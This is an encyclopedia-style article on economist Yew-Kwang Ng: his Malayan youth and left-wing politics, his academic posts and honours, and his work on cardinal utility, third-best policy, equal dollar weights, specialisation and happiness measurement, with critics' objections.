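# Yew-Kwang Ng: career and work in welfare economics, happiness studies and extinction risk

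## Who is Yew-Kwang Ng, and what posts and honours has Ng held?

Yew-Kwang Ng (黄有光, born 7 August 1942) is a Malaysian-Australian economist and an emeritus professor at Monash University in Melbourne. His main field is welfare economics, the study of which policies and arrangements make people better off. He is known among economists for arguing, against much of the profession, that economists can measure happiness and weigh one person's gain against another's loss. People concerned with human extinction read him for his 1991 paper on how cautious humanity should be about measures that might destroy it.

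Many of those later readers belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. In *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, an interview for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2018) credit Ng with independently reaching several of the movement's main positions in work going back to the 1970s. The EA Forum's *Yew-Kwang Ng* entry calls him "a figure of central importance" in the movement's history. Both assessments come from sympathisers. The economists who honoured Ng did so earlier and mostly for other work.

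### Schooling and early politics

Ng was born in Malaya during the Japanese occupation and grew up there under British rule. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2016), he attended Chung Hwa Public School in Butterworth from 1948 to 1955 and Han Chiang High School in Penang from 1956 to 1961. He spent eight years in primary school instead of the usual six because he failed English badly enough to repeat both Year 2 and Year 3, as he explains in *Professor Yew-Kwang Ng* (2021), his reflections for the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia. He thinks repeating those years gave him a sound foundation, since he then topped his class until the second year of high school. After that he slipped to third because left-wing student activities took up most of his time.

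Ng's politics came partly from home. After dinner his father, a small businessman, would set out chairs in front of the family shop for the neighbours to come and talk, and much of the talk was left-wing. The colonial government had banned the communist party in 1948, and party members were fighting a guerrilla war from the mountains. Ng told Wiblin and Harris that poverty troubled him more than colonial rule did, and that he wanted to make the poor better off and "naively" thought communism was the way to do it. Chua's 2013 magazine profile, *The Revolutionary-turned-Economist*, describes a day in 1957 when almost a thousand students from four Chinese schools packed into a hall in Penang to sing and make speeches. They refused a police order to leave, and the police fired tear gas through the windows. Ng was there, and he also took part in strikes and went to the secret meetings held to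 plan them.

At school Ng preferred physics, mathematics and philosophy, but he chose economics at university because he thought it would be the most useful subject for building a communist society. Studying it persuaded him, he told Wiblin and Harris, that capitalism was "not that bad". He gives economics roughly half the credit for his change of mind and attributes the rest to the quarrel between China and the Soviet Union, the failure of the Great Leap Forward (China's forced drive to industrialise, which ended in hunger), and the Cultural Revolution that began in 1966. He followed these events in the news and in letters from brothers and a sister living in China, who at first supported the government but lost faith in it over the years.

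The change was gradual, and by Ng's own account it was not complete when he left for Australia in 1967. Some of his fellow activists later joined the armed communists, and some of those who joined died. Ng said he could not rule out that he would have joined too if he had stayed and his thinking had not shifted. He was in his seventies when he recalled this, and his is the only account of his reasons. He now places himself in the middle or centre-right among people in general, but still on the left among economists.

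### Academic posts

Ng received a Bachelor of Commerce from Nanyang University in Singapore in 1966. By then he had already published a paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, a leading economics journal, on why people buy lottery tickets. He wrote it without a supervisor, and he says it allowed him to skip a master's degree and go straight to doctoral work. He studied at the University of Sydney from 1967 to 1969 and received his PhD in 1971.

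By then he was teaching at the University of New England in New South Wales, as a lecturer in 1970–71 and a senior lecturer in 1972–73. He was a visiting fellow at Nuffield College, Oxford, from October 1973 to July 1974, funded by the Nuffield Foundation. In 1974 he moved to Monash, where he stayed for the rest of his Australian career. He was a reader (the rank below full professor) until 1985, when he took up a personal chair, a professorship created for a particular scholar. He held the chair until the end of 2012 and has been emeritus since. Most of his work that economists cite dates from the Monash years, including a 1979 textbook and a collaboration with Xiaokai Yang on the division of labour.

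His CV also lists more than two dozen visiting posts, a few of which are relevant to his writing. From December 1978 to May 1979 he was at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, where James Buchanan, who later won the Nobel prize for applying economic reasoning to politics, then worked. In 1993 he taught at People's University in Beijing, on an economics training programme run by an American committee. Late that year he worked at a United Nations centre on energy and environment in Denmark, well before his main papers on climate change. He later made long stays in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China, and by 2018 he estimated that he had spent about seven years there in total.

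Ng also wrote for the Chinese-language press. He started soon after Deng Xiaoping began to open up the Chinese economy in December 1978, first in Hong Kong, then in Taiwan and on the mainland, and estimates that he wrote many hundreds of articles. The early ones supported the reforms, explained why capitalism was less bad than readers might suppose, and set out where he thought Marx's economics contradicted itself. When Wiblin and Harris asked whether his writing had influenced policy, Ng said he saw no evidence that it had. He said that China had continued in the direction he hoped for but might well have done so without him, and that no official in any country had ever asked to discuss his ideas.

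In January 2013 Ng returned to Singapore as Albert Winsemius Chair Professor at Nanyang Technological University. The university created the chair in 1997 in memory of a Dutch economist who advised Singapore's government from the early 1960s to the 1980s. Ng held it until April 2019, according to *Professor Ng Yew Kwang*, an author profile on Cambridge University Press's blog, Fifteen Eighty Four. From July 2019 to December 2020 he was Special Chair Professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he had been a regular December visitor in the 2000s. He is now an honorary professor at Peking University's School of Economics. Monash University lists this post as a part-time professorship that began in 2021, and an author note for Open Access Government describes the work as "some online teaching".

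### Honours

Ng's earliest major honour is his fellowship of the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, whose fellows elect new members for distinction in their disciplines. His election is best dated to 1981, the year given by the Academy and his later CV, although his old Monash web page, *Professor Yew-Kwang Ng Home Page*, gives 1980. The 1981 date also fits Ng's remark in 2021 that he had survived "another 40 years" to become a Jubilee Fellow, a title the Academy gives to its longest-standing members.

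He also appears in the 1986 and 1999 editions of *Who's Who in Economics*. The editors chose entries by counting citations, whether favourable or critical.

In 2007 the Economic Society of Australia made Ng a Distinguished Fellow, its highest award. The society gives the award for a contribution to the development of economics as a discipline or profession, and its rules call for a citation in the journal *Economic Record*. Ng's citation was a six-page survey of his work, *Distinguished Fellow of the Economic Society of Australia, 2007* (2008), by Corden, Forsyth and Tombazos. They called him "one of Australia's most important and best internationally known economists". They also quoted the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow, who described Ng as "one of the leading economic theorists of his generation", and Buchanan, who credited him with "major contributions in theoretical Welfare Economics".

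It is a tribute written to accompany a prize that the Society had already decided to give, so it is not an independent assessment. Some of the people in it also had ties to Ng. Ng calls Max Corden, the tribute's first author, "a mentor of mine". Arrow had edited a book with Ng and Yang in 1998, and Buchanan was at Virginia when Ng visited. They were well placed to judge the work but also had reasons to be generous about it.

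In 2018 Ng gave the first Atkinson Memorial Lecture at the University of Oxford, speaking on extinction and animal welfare. The series is in memory of Tony Atkinson, a British economist who studied inequality. From 2018 to 2023 Ng also sat on the advisory board of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre that studied how to do the most good with limited resources. In 2025 Peking University gave him its Award for Outstanding Educational Contribution, which, as its name indicates, is not a research prize. Ng made a large gift to the university the same year.

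### Recent activity

That gift, of more than ten million yuan (about US$1.5 million), helped set up a scholarship at Peking University's School of Economics. In 2024 Ng published *Do We Survive Our Biological Death?*, a book on whether the mind outlives the body. He has also given £2 million for research on the question to the Society for Psychical Research, a British body that investigates claims of paranormal experience. According to the society's *SPR’s Largest Donation for Survival Research Received*, he first meant to leave most of the money in his will but then decided to give it immediately. The society has named the fund after him and, in its *Invitation for Proposals* (2026), asks for projects that produce new evidence of survival, bring together existing evidence or develop theory from it.

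### Utility, welfare and comparison

Ng lists his main contributions in *More Important Contributions in Economics*, which Fudan University hosts. The list has fifteen headings and includes the origin of the universe. The first heading is "the necessity of cardinal utility", and most of his other work in welfare economics depends on what he means by it.

Suppose that Ana and Ben share an office and must set the heating at 18, 20 or 24 degrees. Ana likes 24 best, then 20, then 18, and Ben's order is the reverse. Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. If it is only *ordinal*, it gives just the ranking, so Ana's scores for 18, 20 and 24 degrees could be 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300. With *cardinal* utility, the size of the differences is meaningful. If Ana's scores are 0, 8 and 10, the first two degrees matter four times as much to her as the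 next four. Ben's scores may be 10, 8 and 0, but his points and Ana's could still be in different units. An *interpersonal comparison* establishes how much a point for one person counts relative to a point for the other. If their points count equally, 20 degrees gives the highest total, 16 against 10 for either extreme. If each of Ben's points counts as much as ten of Ana's, the best setting is 18. Utility here measures preference, which Ng distinguishes from *welfare*, by which he means net happiness, or enjoyment minus suffering. Ana may want 24 degrees for the sake of the office plants but be more comfortable herself at 20, so her utility would be highest at 24 and her welfare at 20.

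Many twentieth-century economists accepted only ordinal utility. People's choices show how they rank their options, and these economists doubted that anyone could observe more than that, least of all when comparing two people. Ng told Wiblin and Harris that a "new welfare economics" emerged from about the 1930s, whose proponents hoped to make the subject more scientific by giving up interpersonal comparisons. Suppose two people share an office, and any change in the heating pleases one and annoys the other. An economist who has only their two rankings has no ground for calling 20 degrees better than 18. Ng wants to go back to adding up individual welfare and using the total to guide policy, as the older school did. "My view in welfare economics is very old," he said, amused that the Chinese press had described him some years before the interview as a representative of the new welfare economics.

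## What did Ng contribute to welfare economics?

### Lottery tickets and textbooks

Ng's first paper, *Why do People Buy Lottery Tickets?* (Ng 1965), was about the choices of a single person, so it did not involve adding up different people's welfare. It addressed the old puzzle of why many people who dislike risk still buy lottery tickets, which on average pay back less than they cost. Ng's explanation was that some large purchases, such as a freezer, cannot be divided into smaller ones.

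Suppose a woman has $650 and wants a freezer that costs $500. The freezer is worth 12 points to her, and her other spending is worth the square root of the dollars she spends, so each extra dollar adds a little less than the one before. Without the freezer she gets √650, or about 25.5 points. If she buys it, she has $150 left and gets √150 + 12, or about 24.2. She could instead make a fair bet of $250 on a coin toss. If she loses, she has $400, doesn't buy the freezer and gets 20 points. If she wins, she has $900, buys the freezer and gets √400 + 12, or 32 points. The bet gives her an average of 26 points, more than either safe option. A real lottery pays out less on average than a fair bet, so the large purchase has to add enough value to make up the difference.

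Crossley, Low and Smith (2013), in *Do Consumers Gamble to Convexify?*, trace to a 1980 paper the objection that such gambling is irrational for people who can borrow the money instead. Later theorists showed that the motive can survive when the interest rate on borrowing is higher than the rate on savings. Crossley and colleagues then tested the idea on British household data. Among people likely to be short of credit, an inheritance had less than 15 per cent of the effect of a gambling win of the same size on purchases of durable goods such as freezers. Among everyone else, the source of the money made no difference. We would expect this pattern if people short of credit gamble when they are close to affording something big. This cannot be the only motive, since people with plenty of credit gamble too.

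By the time Ng published his textbook *Welfare Economics* in 1979, he had turned to the question of how to judge outcomes for a whole society. In its 2004 successor, *Welfare Economics: Towards a More Complete Analysis*, he presented his own results on policy alongside the standard theory and argued that the subject should move from preference to happiness. Three of his papers, from 1975, 1977 and 1984, contain the main arguments.

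### Adding up what people can notice

In *Bentham or Bergson?*, Ng (1975) proposed a common unit for comparing people's utility. The title refers to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to add up happiness, and Abram Bergson, who left open how a society should combine its members' utilities.

Ng started from the fact that people cannot perceive very small differences, a limit he calls finite sensibility. Someone who takes two spoonfuls of sugar in coffee may be unable to tell 2 from 1.9, or 1.9 from 1.8, and still prefer 2 to 1.8. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth had assumed that the smallest noticeable increment of pleasure is equal for everyone. Ng wanted to derive this equality from a premise that non-utilitarians could accept. His premise, the weak majority principle, is that if at least half of a population prefers one outcome and nobody prefers the other, the first is better for society.

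An example with four people shows how the principle leads to a sum of utilities. One unit of utility is the largest change that a person cannot notice. Society makes two changes, one after the other.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Nobody notices the first change. If Ana's and Ben's gains were slightly larger, they would notice, and by the principle the change would be an improvement. If Carla's and Dev's losses were slightly larger instead, it would be a change for the worse. So at the boundary, provided that social welfare does not jump, the change leaves it the same. The same holds for the second change. After both, Ben and Carla are back where they began, Ana is two units up, Dev is two units down, and social welfare is unchanged. This result does not depend on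 which people gain or how well off they were. A one-unit gain for one person therefore always offsets a one-unit loss for another, which amounts to adding up utilities with equal weights. Ng and the philosopher Peter Singer defended this derivation against critics in *An argument for utilitarianism* (1990).

People may differ, however, in how finely they perceive. If Ana can distinguish twenty steps between freezing and comfortable and Ben only ten, warming the office counts twice as much for Ana. Ng accepted this consequence in a 2024 paper, arguing that the size of a person's smallest noticeable step on any given scale is a matter of convention, since one can always rescale so that each person's step equals one. Every step then counts equally, and someone with more steps has more utility at stake. Rescaling keeps the arithmetic consistent, but it does not show that Ana's steps feel as large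 as Ben's. That equality comes from the weak majority principle, which lets any noticeable gain outweigh any unnoticeable loss, no matter who gains or loses. Anyone who thinks Ben may feel fewer but bigger steps has to reject the principle, even though it looks harmless.

The economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) derived much the same sum from a different assumption: if only one person's goods change, society should prefer whatever that person prefers. They concluded that consumers' choices are enough, at least in principle, to compare people's utilities. They also objected that Ng's principle would let society take a cent from someone who would not notice and give it to someone who would, which feels like deception. Ng answered that their own theory supports the same transfer. He added that their assumption works only if people care about nothing but their own goods, and that market data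 are usually too coarse for the comparisons, so researchers would also need experiments.

Many people would also give extra weight to those who are badly off. Ng thinks this intuition is sound for money but mistaken for utility. An extra dollar already counts for more when it goes to a poor person, because it raises their utility more, so weighting the utility as well would count the same thing twice. This is a reply to people who have confused money with utility, but not to someone who has converted dollars to utility and still thinks a gain matters more when its recipient is worse off.

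### Policy when information is poor

An economist who knows what to maximise still has to choose policies in an economy full of faults. Standard theory lists conditions for an efficient market, such as that each price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one condition fails and nobody can repair it, meeting the others may make things worse. For example, if drivers pay nothing for the congestion they cause, raising train fares to their full cost may push passengers onto the roads and do more harm than good. This problem, known as the *second best*, is common. Ng (2004), in *First, Second or Third Best?*, notes that monopoly power is practically impossible to remove where large producers have lower costs. Working out the best policy for one market would then require knowledge of all the others.

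Ng published his answer, the theory of *third best*, in 1977, and a journal reprinted it forty years later as *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best* (Ng 2017). His advice depends on how much the policymaker knows. For example, a factory's emissions might do $50 of damage per tonne. If the economy had no other distortions, the right tax would be $50. With other distortions, the best tax may be $30, if a higher tax would make buyers switch to a dirtier, untaxed product, or $70, if a subsidy makes the factory produce too much. The example assumes that the harm from a wrong tax grows with the square of the error.

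If officials have no idea which way to adjust the tax, Ng calls their situation informational poverty. A $50 tax is then $20 out whether the best tax is $30 or $70, and the harm, measured as the square of the error, is 400. A $60 tax is out by either $30 or $10, so the harm is 900 or 100, an average of 500. The officials therefore do best to keep to the simple rule and charge $50. Under informational scarcity, they know the direction but not the distance. If they know that buyers would switch to the dirtier product, they should set the tax somewhat below $50. With complete information, they can set it at exactly $30. The case for the simple rule assumes that each further step away from the best policy does more harm than the last.

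Ng (2020), in *Ten Rules for Public Economic Policy*, applied the same reasoning to free trade. Where costs fall as an industry grows, a well-chosen tariff might in theory beat free trade. Ng doubts that governments know enough to choose one, and he thinks interest groups can manipulate complicated rules more easily than simple ones. Ng (2020) also extended the theory to altruism, advising effective altruists to concentrate on areas where things are seriously wrong and to allow for side effects when they have information about them.

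Lipsey became the theory's main critic in a 2017 journal issue that he and Ng edited together. In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, he first shows why the matter is of practical interest by listing those who had cited Ng in support of simple rules, including the Productivity Commission, an advisory body of the Australian government. He then objects that Ng's proof starts from an economy that had no distortions until one appeared elsewhere. Real officials start with many distortions already in place and a tax of perhaps $20. If they do not know whether to raise or lower it, Ng's own arithmetic implies that they should leave it where it is. Lipsey also denies that the harm from an error can keep accelerating as the error grows. Even a prohibitive tax on peanuts could not reduce a nation's welfare to nothing, so beyond some point a larger error does little further damage.

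Ng replied that governments should tax heavy polluters even if they know nothing about how the tax interacts with faults elsewhere in the economy, and that raising too low a tax to the full amount increases the expected gain. Lipsey rejected this in a second paper, *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, saying that an argument about small steps cannot justify a large jump.

The disagreement depends on what the officials believe. If they think $30 and $70 are equally likely to be the best tax, staying at $20 causes an average harm of 1,300, compared with 400 at $50, so Ng is right that they should move to $50. Lipsey is right that they should stay at $20 if they think the best tax is as likely to be below that as above it. An official who knows that a tonne does $50 of damage has a reason to guess somewhere near $50, so Ng's argument is the stronger one for pollution. His rule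 is harder to defend in markets where nobody has a comparable figure to start from.

### A dollar is a dollar

In 1974 Ng had lunch with Ross Parish, an economist he calls his mentor. Parish objected to colleagues, among them the future Nobel laureate James Mirrlees, who counted a dollar for the poor as worth four times a dollar for the rich in cost-benefit analysis. Parish thought a dollar should count equally for rich and poor. Ng thought some such weighting made sense, since extra money does more for a poor person, and he set out to show that the ratio should be about 16 to 1. He ended up proving Parish's rule instead and published the result in 1984 as "Quasi-Pareto Social Improvements". Ng (2023), in *Welfare economics*, writes that "my right-wing brain beat my left-wing heart" and offers the story as evidence that logic, not ideology, led him to the conclusion. He had told a shorter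 version in his 2018 Oxford lecture, published as Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*.

In his 2024 paper, Ng illustrates this argument with a project that would make the rich $8 million better off and the poor $5 million worse off. The poor may well lose more welfare than the rich gain, which would seem a good reason to refuse the project if the government could not compensate them. But it could compensate them by taxing the rich an extra $7 million and paying the poor an extra $6 million. Each group would then be $1 million better off than before, and $1 million would be left in the treasury. Taxes and transfers can therefore protect the poor at a lower cost than refusing the project, which would deny the rich $8 million to save the poor $5 million.

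Most economists would object that higher taxes discourage people from earning, but Ng replies that refusing the project discourages them too. A person deciding how hard to work considers everything that comes with a higher income. If the government regularly turns down projects because they favour the rich, being rich is worth less, just as it would be under a higher tax. Replacing those refusals with a matching tax therefore leaves the incentive to earn unchanged, and society keeps the $3 million by which the project's gains exceed its losses. A *Pareto improvement* makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Ng claims only a "quasi-Pareto" improvement, in which each income group gains as a whole but some of its members may lose, because no tax system can compensate every individual exactly.

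Ng has used this argument against rent control. When rents in Australia rose sharply in 2023, the Greens called for a two-year freeze. Ng argued that a freeze usually gives tenants less than it takes from landlords, who respond by letting fewer homes and neglecting repairs. He also argued that renting is not a reliable sign of poverty, since many landlords are retired and many tenants are young people whose incomes will rise. He makes the same point about subsidies for basic goods, noting that Madonna may eat less rice than he does without being poorer. He thinks the government should instead identify people with low incomes and give them money.

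The weak point is that the promised redistribution may never happen. If a legislature approves the project but fails to pass the transfer, the poor are $5 million worse off, and by Ng's own measure total welfare may have fallen. Ng concedes that inefficient measures aimed at equality may be justified where general redistribution is absent or very ineffective, but he adds that rich people powerful enough to escape taxes will probably escape those measures as well. This is plausible for a rent freeze, which landlords can find ways around. It does not fit the project in his example, because when a government refuses a project the rich have nothing to escape. The rule therefore suits governments that already redistribute a good deal but can do harm under others.

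Other economists have objected to equal weights without naming Ng. Peter Hammond complained that adding up money gains puts a billionaire's slightly better wine on a par with life-saving treatment for a poor child. Ng would tax the billionaire and help the family, which again depends on someone doing it. Hendren (2020) used American tax returns to estimate what it costs the government to move money between income groups, including the effect on people's earnings. He concluded that a gain to the poor should count for about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the same gain to the rich, even if efficiency is the only aim. With those weights, the $5 million loss in Ng's example counts as $7.5 to $10 million, so the $8 million project may no longer be worthwhile. Ng's case for equal weights holds if earning more gives people a share of the project's benefits, because the project then encourages work while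 the tax discourages it. If the benefits go to particular people whatever they earn, nothing offsets the tax's effect on work.

### Firms, demand and specialisation

From the late 1970s Ng also worked on what he came to call *mesoeconomics*, an attempt to combine the study of single firms with the study of whole economies. His main work on it is a 1986 book of that name. He analyses a representative firm that has some power over its price and is affected by total spending, the general price level and its own expectations. Under perfect competition, a fall in total spending lowers all prices and leaves output unchanged. But if a firm that sets its own price expects its costs to stay the same, it may profit most by keeping its price and producing less. If all firms do this, workers lose their jobs, as Keynesians predict. If firms expect costs and prices to fall in step with spending, they cut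 their prices and output recovers, as monetarists predict. Ng treats both results as special cases of his model. In a 2008 tribute, Corden and colleagues wrote that the model's conclusions fit the evidence better than those of any competing macroeconomic model. Ng seems to have been less happy with its reception. In the title of a 1998 chapter, he asks why economists fail to see that money can affect output when competition is imperfect.

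With Xiaokai Yang, Ng studied why people specialise, a question that Adam Smith had made central and later economists had neglected. In the usual models, producers and consumers are separate, and everyone decides whether to do slightly more or less of something. In *Specialization and Economic Organization* (1993), Yang and Ng treat each person as both a producer and a consumer who must first decide which goods to make and which to buy. Specialists produce more, but they have to trade for everything else, which is costly. When trading is expensive, people make most things for themselves. As it becomes cheaper, they specialise further and markets grow. Better roads can then be worth more than the time they save, because they make new kinds of specialisation worthwhile. Ng credits Yang as the book's "major contributor" in his annotated list of publications, *Economics (Chronological Order)*.

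### Contested markets

In *Markets and Morals: Justifying Kidney Sales and Legalizing Prostitution* (2019), Ng applied his welfare economics to trades that many people think should not exist. The economic case begins with the gains from exchange. A ban on kidney sales stops a trade that both a patient and a willing, healthy seller want. Critics often reply that only the poor would sell. By the logic of Ng's 1984 paper, that is a reason to give poor people more money rather than ban sales, because a ban leaves them just as poor and takes away an option. Ng has also suggested a milder way to obtain more organs: treating everyone as a donor after death unless they have opted out.

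In a 2020 column, Ng suggested that legalising polyandry, the marriage of one woman to several husbands, could ease the problems caused by China's surplus of men. He said he planned another column on the pros and cons of legalising prostitution. Some online critics called his argument misogynistic and offensive, and others objected that polyandry was contrary to traditional marriage. Ng thinks that only the welfare of individuals ultimately matters, so he gives tradition no weight of its own. The charge of misogyny is harder for him to dismiss, because the case for legalisation assumes that everyone who takes part does so freely, and a shortage of wives gives families and suitors a motive to pressure women.

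## Why did Ng turn to happiness, and whose happiness counts?

Ng published his first paper on happiness in 1978, four years after Richard Easterlin's, which Ng counts as the first by any economist. He thought welfare economics was incomplete because it studied what people prefer but not whether getting it makes them happy. In *From preference to happiness*, Ng (2003) explains that he wants money to buy goods, goods to consume, and consumption to satisfy his preferences, but he wants happiness for its own sake.

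Ng uses "happiness" to mean net enjoyment, which he also calls welfare, with each feeling weighted by its intensity and duration. Three hours of enjoyment at an intensity of 4 and two hours of discomfort at an intensity of 1 come to 12 minus 2, or 10 units. The feelings may be as simple as the taste of food or as complex as pride.

### Where preference and happiness part

Ng gives three reasons why people do not always prefer what would make them happiest. If they did, economists could study preferences alone and lose nothing. One reason is ignorance. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, Ng (1997) notes that most people expect a big windfall to transform their lives, although a well-known study found lottery winners no happier than a comparison group.

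People also care about others. In *Happiness*, a free book that brings together his work on the subject, Ng (2022) asks readers to imagine choosing between two buttons. The first gives you a life of bliss and sends everyone else to hell. The second gives you very slightly less bliss and everyone else a pleasant life. You will forget the choice at once, so neither guilt nor satisfaction can affect your happiness afterwards. Most people would press the second button, knowingly giving up some of their own happiness.

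The third reason is imperfect rationality. While running a survey on saving, Ng met a healthy young man who said he would save nothing even at 500 per cent interest. He gave way only when Ng asked what he would do if a dollar saved now became a million next year. Ng explains this partly through biology. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, whether or not this makes the parents happy. Brain research also suggests that wanting and liking depend on different systems, so that an addictive drug can produce a craving far stronger than the pleasure it brings. In the 2003 paper, Ng argues that an inherited urge to accumulate, which advertising strengthens, gives people a lasting bias towards material goods.

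Ng defines a preference as irrational if it lowers a person's own happiness and neither ignorance nor concern for others explains it. By this definition, someone who keeps a promise at the expense of everyone's happiness, simply because promises matter, is irrational. Ng admits that this is controversial and invites readers to substitute "irrational according to the objective of welfare maximization". Ignorance, concern for others and irrationality then cover every preference that lowers a person's own happiness, but this cannot show that happiness is the right objective, because the definition already assumes it.

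Whether a government counts preferences or happiness can change which policy it chooses. In the mid-1960s Singapore's government took over a cemetery for development and moved the graves. Many families would not have agreed to this even for millions of dollars, so the plan would have failed a cost-benefit test based on their preferences. Ng thinks they suffered little once the decision was no longer theirs to make, and that the development raised welfare. He calls the case exceptional and says it does not justify autocratic government. But he gives no measure of how the families felt, and a government needs such a measure if it overrides what people want for the sake of their happiness.

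### Measuring happiness so that people can be compared

Many economists doubt that such a measure is possible. Ng replies with three situations: your life as it is, the same life plus an ant bite, and the same life plus being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid. You and anyone watching can obviously tell that the gap between the second and third is bigger than the gap between the first and second. If preferences were only rankings, you could say only that the first is better than the second and the second better than the third. Ng accepts that closer cases are hard to judge. It can also be hard to tell which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, but the volume of water is still a quantity.

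Willem van der Deijl's 2023 review of *Happiness* finds Ng's view that happiness comes in amounts plausible, but treats whether the available methods measure those amounts reliably as a separate question. The acid example does not help answer that second question, since researchers mostly need to compare people whose lives are not so different.

Ng proposes two improvements to ordinary surveys. The first is a meaningful zero, the point where good and bad feelings cancel out. Many people rating their happiness from 0 to 10 treat 5 as neutral, but someone used to Chinese schools, where the pass mark is usually 60 out of 100, may choose 6. A survey can avoid the problem by telling everyone that 5 means neutral. The second improvement is a common unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice.

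Suppose that Ana and Ben rate how happy they feel at this moment. Ana says 8 and Ben says 7.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from 0 to 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Answer that means "neutral" to this person | 5 | 6 |
| Points above neutral | 3 | 1 |
| Noticeable steps in each point | 2 | 10 |
| Noticeable steps above neutral | 6 | 10 |

Ana scores one point higher than Ben on the ordinary survey and two points higher after the correction for the zero. But Ana can distinguish only two steps within each of her points, while Ben can distinguish ten within each of his, so Ben is happier by Ng's measure, 10 to 6.

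Ng tried out the method in an exploratory survey published in 1996. It is much more demanding for respondents than giving a rating, so he suggests using it on small representative samples and working out how the results correspond to ordinary answers from large samples. Van der Deijl calls Ng's defence "quite quick" but thinks happiness researchers could usefully explore the method.

The common unit also depends on an ethical argument. Ben's ten steps amount to more happiness than Ana's six only if every noticeable step counts equally, a claim Ng tried to prove in 1975. He and Singer argued for it again in a 1981 paper. People who reject that argument can still use Ng's zero point, which requires only that a life with equal amounts of good and bad feeling is neutral for the person living it.

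### How much happiness does money buy?

Ng concludes from surveys of happiness and income that once people have the necessities and some comfort, further consumption adds little to a society's happiness. He cites a 1998 finding that the link between average income and happiness across countries disappears above about US$5,000 a year per person. He also notes that real income per person in the United States tripled between the 1940s and 1998, but the share of Americans who called themselves very happy stayed at around 30 per cent.

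Ng offers three explanations. People get used to a higher standard of living, and he cites an estimate that up to 80 per cent of the gain they expect from extra income vanishes once they have it. They also compare themselves with others. When a child's schoolmates all receive expensive birthday presents, the parents feel they must give one too, and if every family spends more, no child is ahead. Finally, producing all these goods damages the environment.

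Later evidence weakens the claim about a threshold. In a 2008 study, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that people in richer countries are happier, with no sign of a cut-off. They also attributed much of the apparent stagnation in Japan, another of Ng's examples, to changes in the survey questions. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers re-examined happiness reports that about 33,000 employed Americans had made on their phones during the day. For most people, happiness kept rising with income well beyond $100,000. It levelled off at about that income only among the least happy fifth or so.

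These results are compatible with much of Ng's argument. In the American data, happiness rises by about the same amount when income doubles from $50,000 to $100,000 as when it doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, so an extra dollar does less for the rich. The study also compares people with different incomes at one time. If part of the benefit of a high income comes from being ahead of others, not everyone can gain that part at once. The flat trend in American happiness fits this explanation, although Ng concedes that people may have raised their standard for what counts as "very happy".

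### The case for public spending

If private consumption is partly a contest that nobody can win, governments can tax some of it away at less cost than economists usually assume. According to Ng, economists on average put the cost of a dollar of public spending at about $1.30, because taxes discourage work. One well-known estimate is $2.65.

Ng thinks such figures leave out how the spending affects the incentive to work. Suppose a government takes $20 of every $100 earned and spends it on police who protect property. The tax alone would make earning less attractive, but a person may prefer a safe $80 to an unsafe $100. The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow had argued more generally in 1996 that if the tax at each income level matches the benefit people there receive, their reward for working does not change. Ng accepts that this is only roughly true in practice, since people evade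 taxes and some benefits do not rise with income.

Ng even thinks that some taxes leave the buyer no worse off. A man might buy a $5,000 diamond ring to show how much he is willing to spend. If a tax doubles the price of diamonds, he can spend the same $5,000 on a smaller stone and make the same impression, while the government collects $2,500. Few goods are valued purely for their price, so this example is the most favourable case for the principle.

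Ng would spend the money mainly on research, education and the environment. Research and a cleaner environment benefit people all over the world for generations, but each government mostly counts the near-term gains to its own citizens. Ng also uses the same findings on income to argue for spending more to prevent human extinction. They imply that the cost of raising revenue is lower, but do not show that a particular programme makes anyone happier.

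### An index of national success

Ng also wanted governments to have a better target than national income. In 2008 he proposed the *environmentally responsible happy nation index*. It builds on the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven's measure of happy life years, which multiplies a country's average happiness (on a scale from 0 to 1) by its life expectancy.

Veenhoven's measure can rank a long, unhappy life above a shorter, happier one. A hundred years at 4 out of 10 scores 40, and sixty years at 6.5 scores 39. But 4 is below the neutral point of 5, so each extra year at that level adds to the misery. Ng therefore subtracts 5 from the happiness score before multiplying by years of life, which gives the first life −10 and the second 9. He then subtracts the environmental harm a country does to the rest of the world and to future people, measured in happy life years per head of its own population.

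Ng and three co-authors updated the index in 2016. Some of their results, rounded, are:

| Country | Well-being (0–10) | Life expectancy | Net happy life years | Harm to others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7.8 | 80.1 | 22.2 | 0.3 | 21.9 |
| Canada | 7.7 | 81.2 | 21.5 | 0.7 | 20.9 |
| Australia | 7.4 | 82.0 | 19.7 | 1.2 | 18.6 |
| Costa Rica | 7.3 | 79.7 | 18.1 | 0.1 | 18.0 |
| United States | 7.2 | 78.7 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 16.7 |

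Costa Rica comes out ahead of the much richer United States, as Ng would hope. But the deduction for environmental harm is small, and even Australia loses little more than one happy life year. The deduction is also uncertain. In the 2008 version, Canada scored well above the United States because its emissions per person were lower, but in 2016 its estimated harm per person was higher. Ng calls his early figures rough and argues that economists did not wait for perfect data before using national income. The index also relies on surveys of life satisfaction, which he considers a poorer measure than happiness because people judge their satisfaction against what they had hoped for.

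### Is happiness the only thing of value?

Ng's whole programme assumes that only happiness is good in itself. He argues that a world with no feeling beings would contain nothing of value, that pain is bad and happiness good, and that anything else must therefore matter only through its effects on happiness. Van der Deijl sympathises but points out that the conclusion does not follow. A film needs pictures, yet its soundtrack can also make it better. Similarly, value may require beings who can feel, but their friendships and knowledge may be good for them apart from any pleasure.

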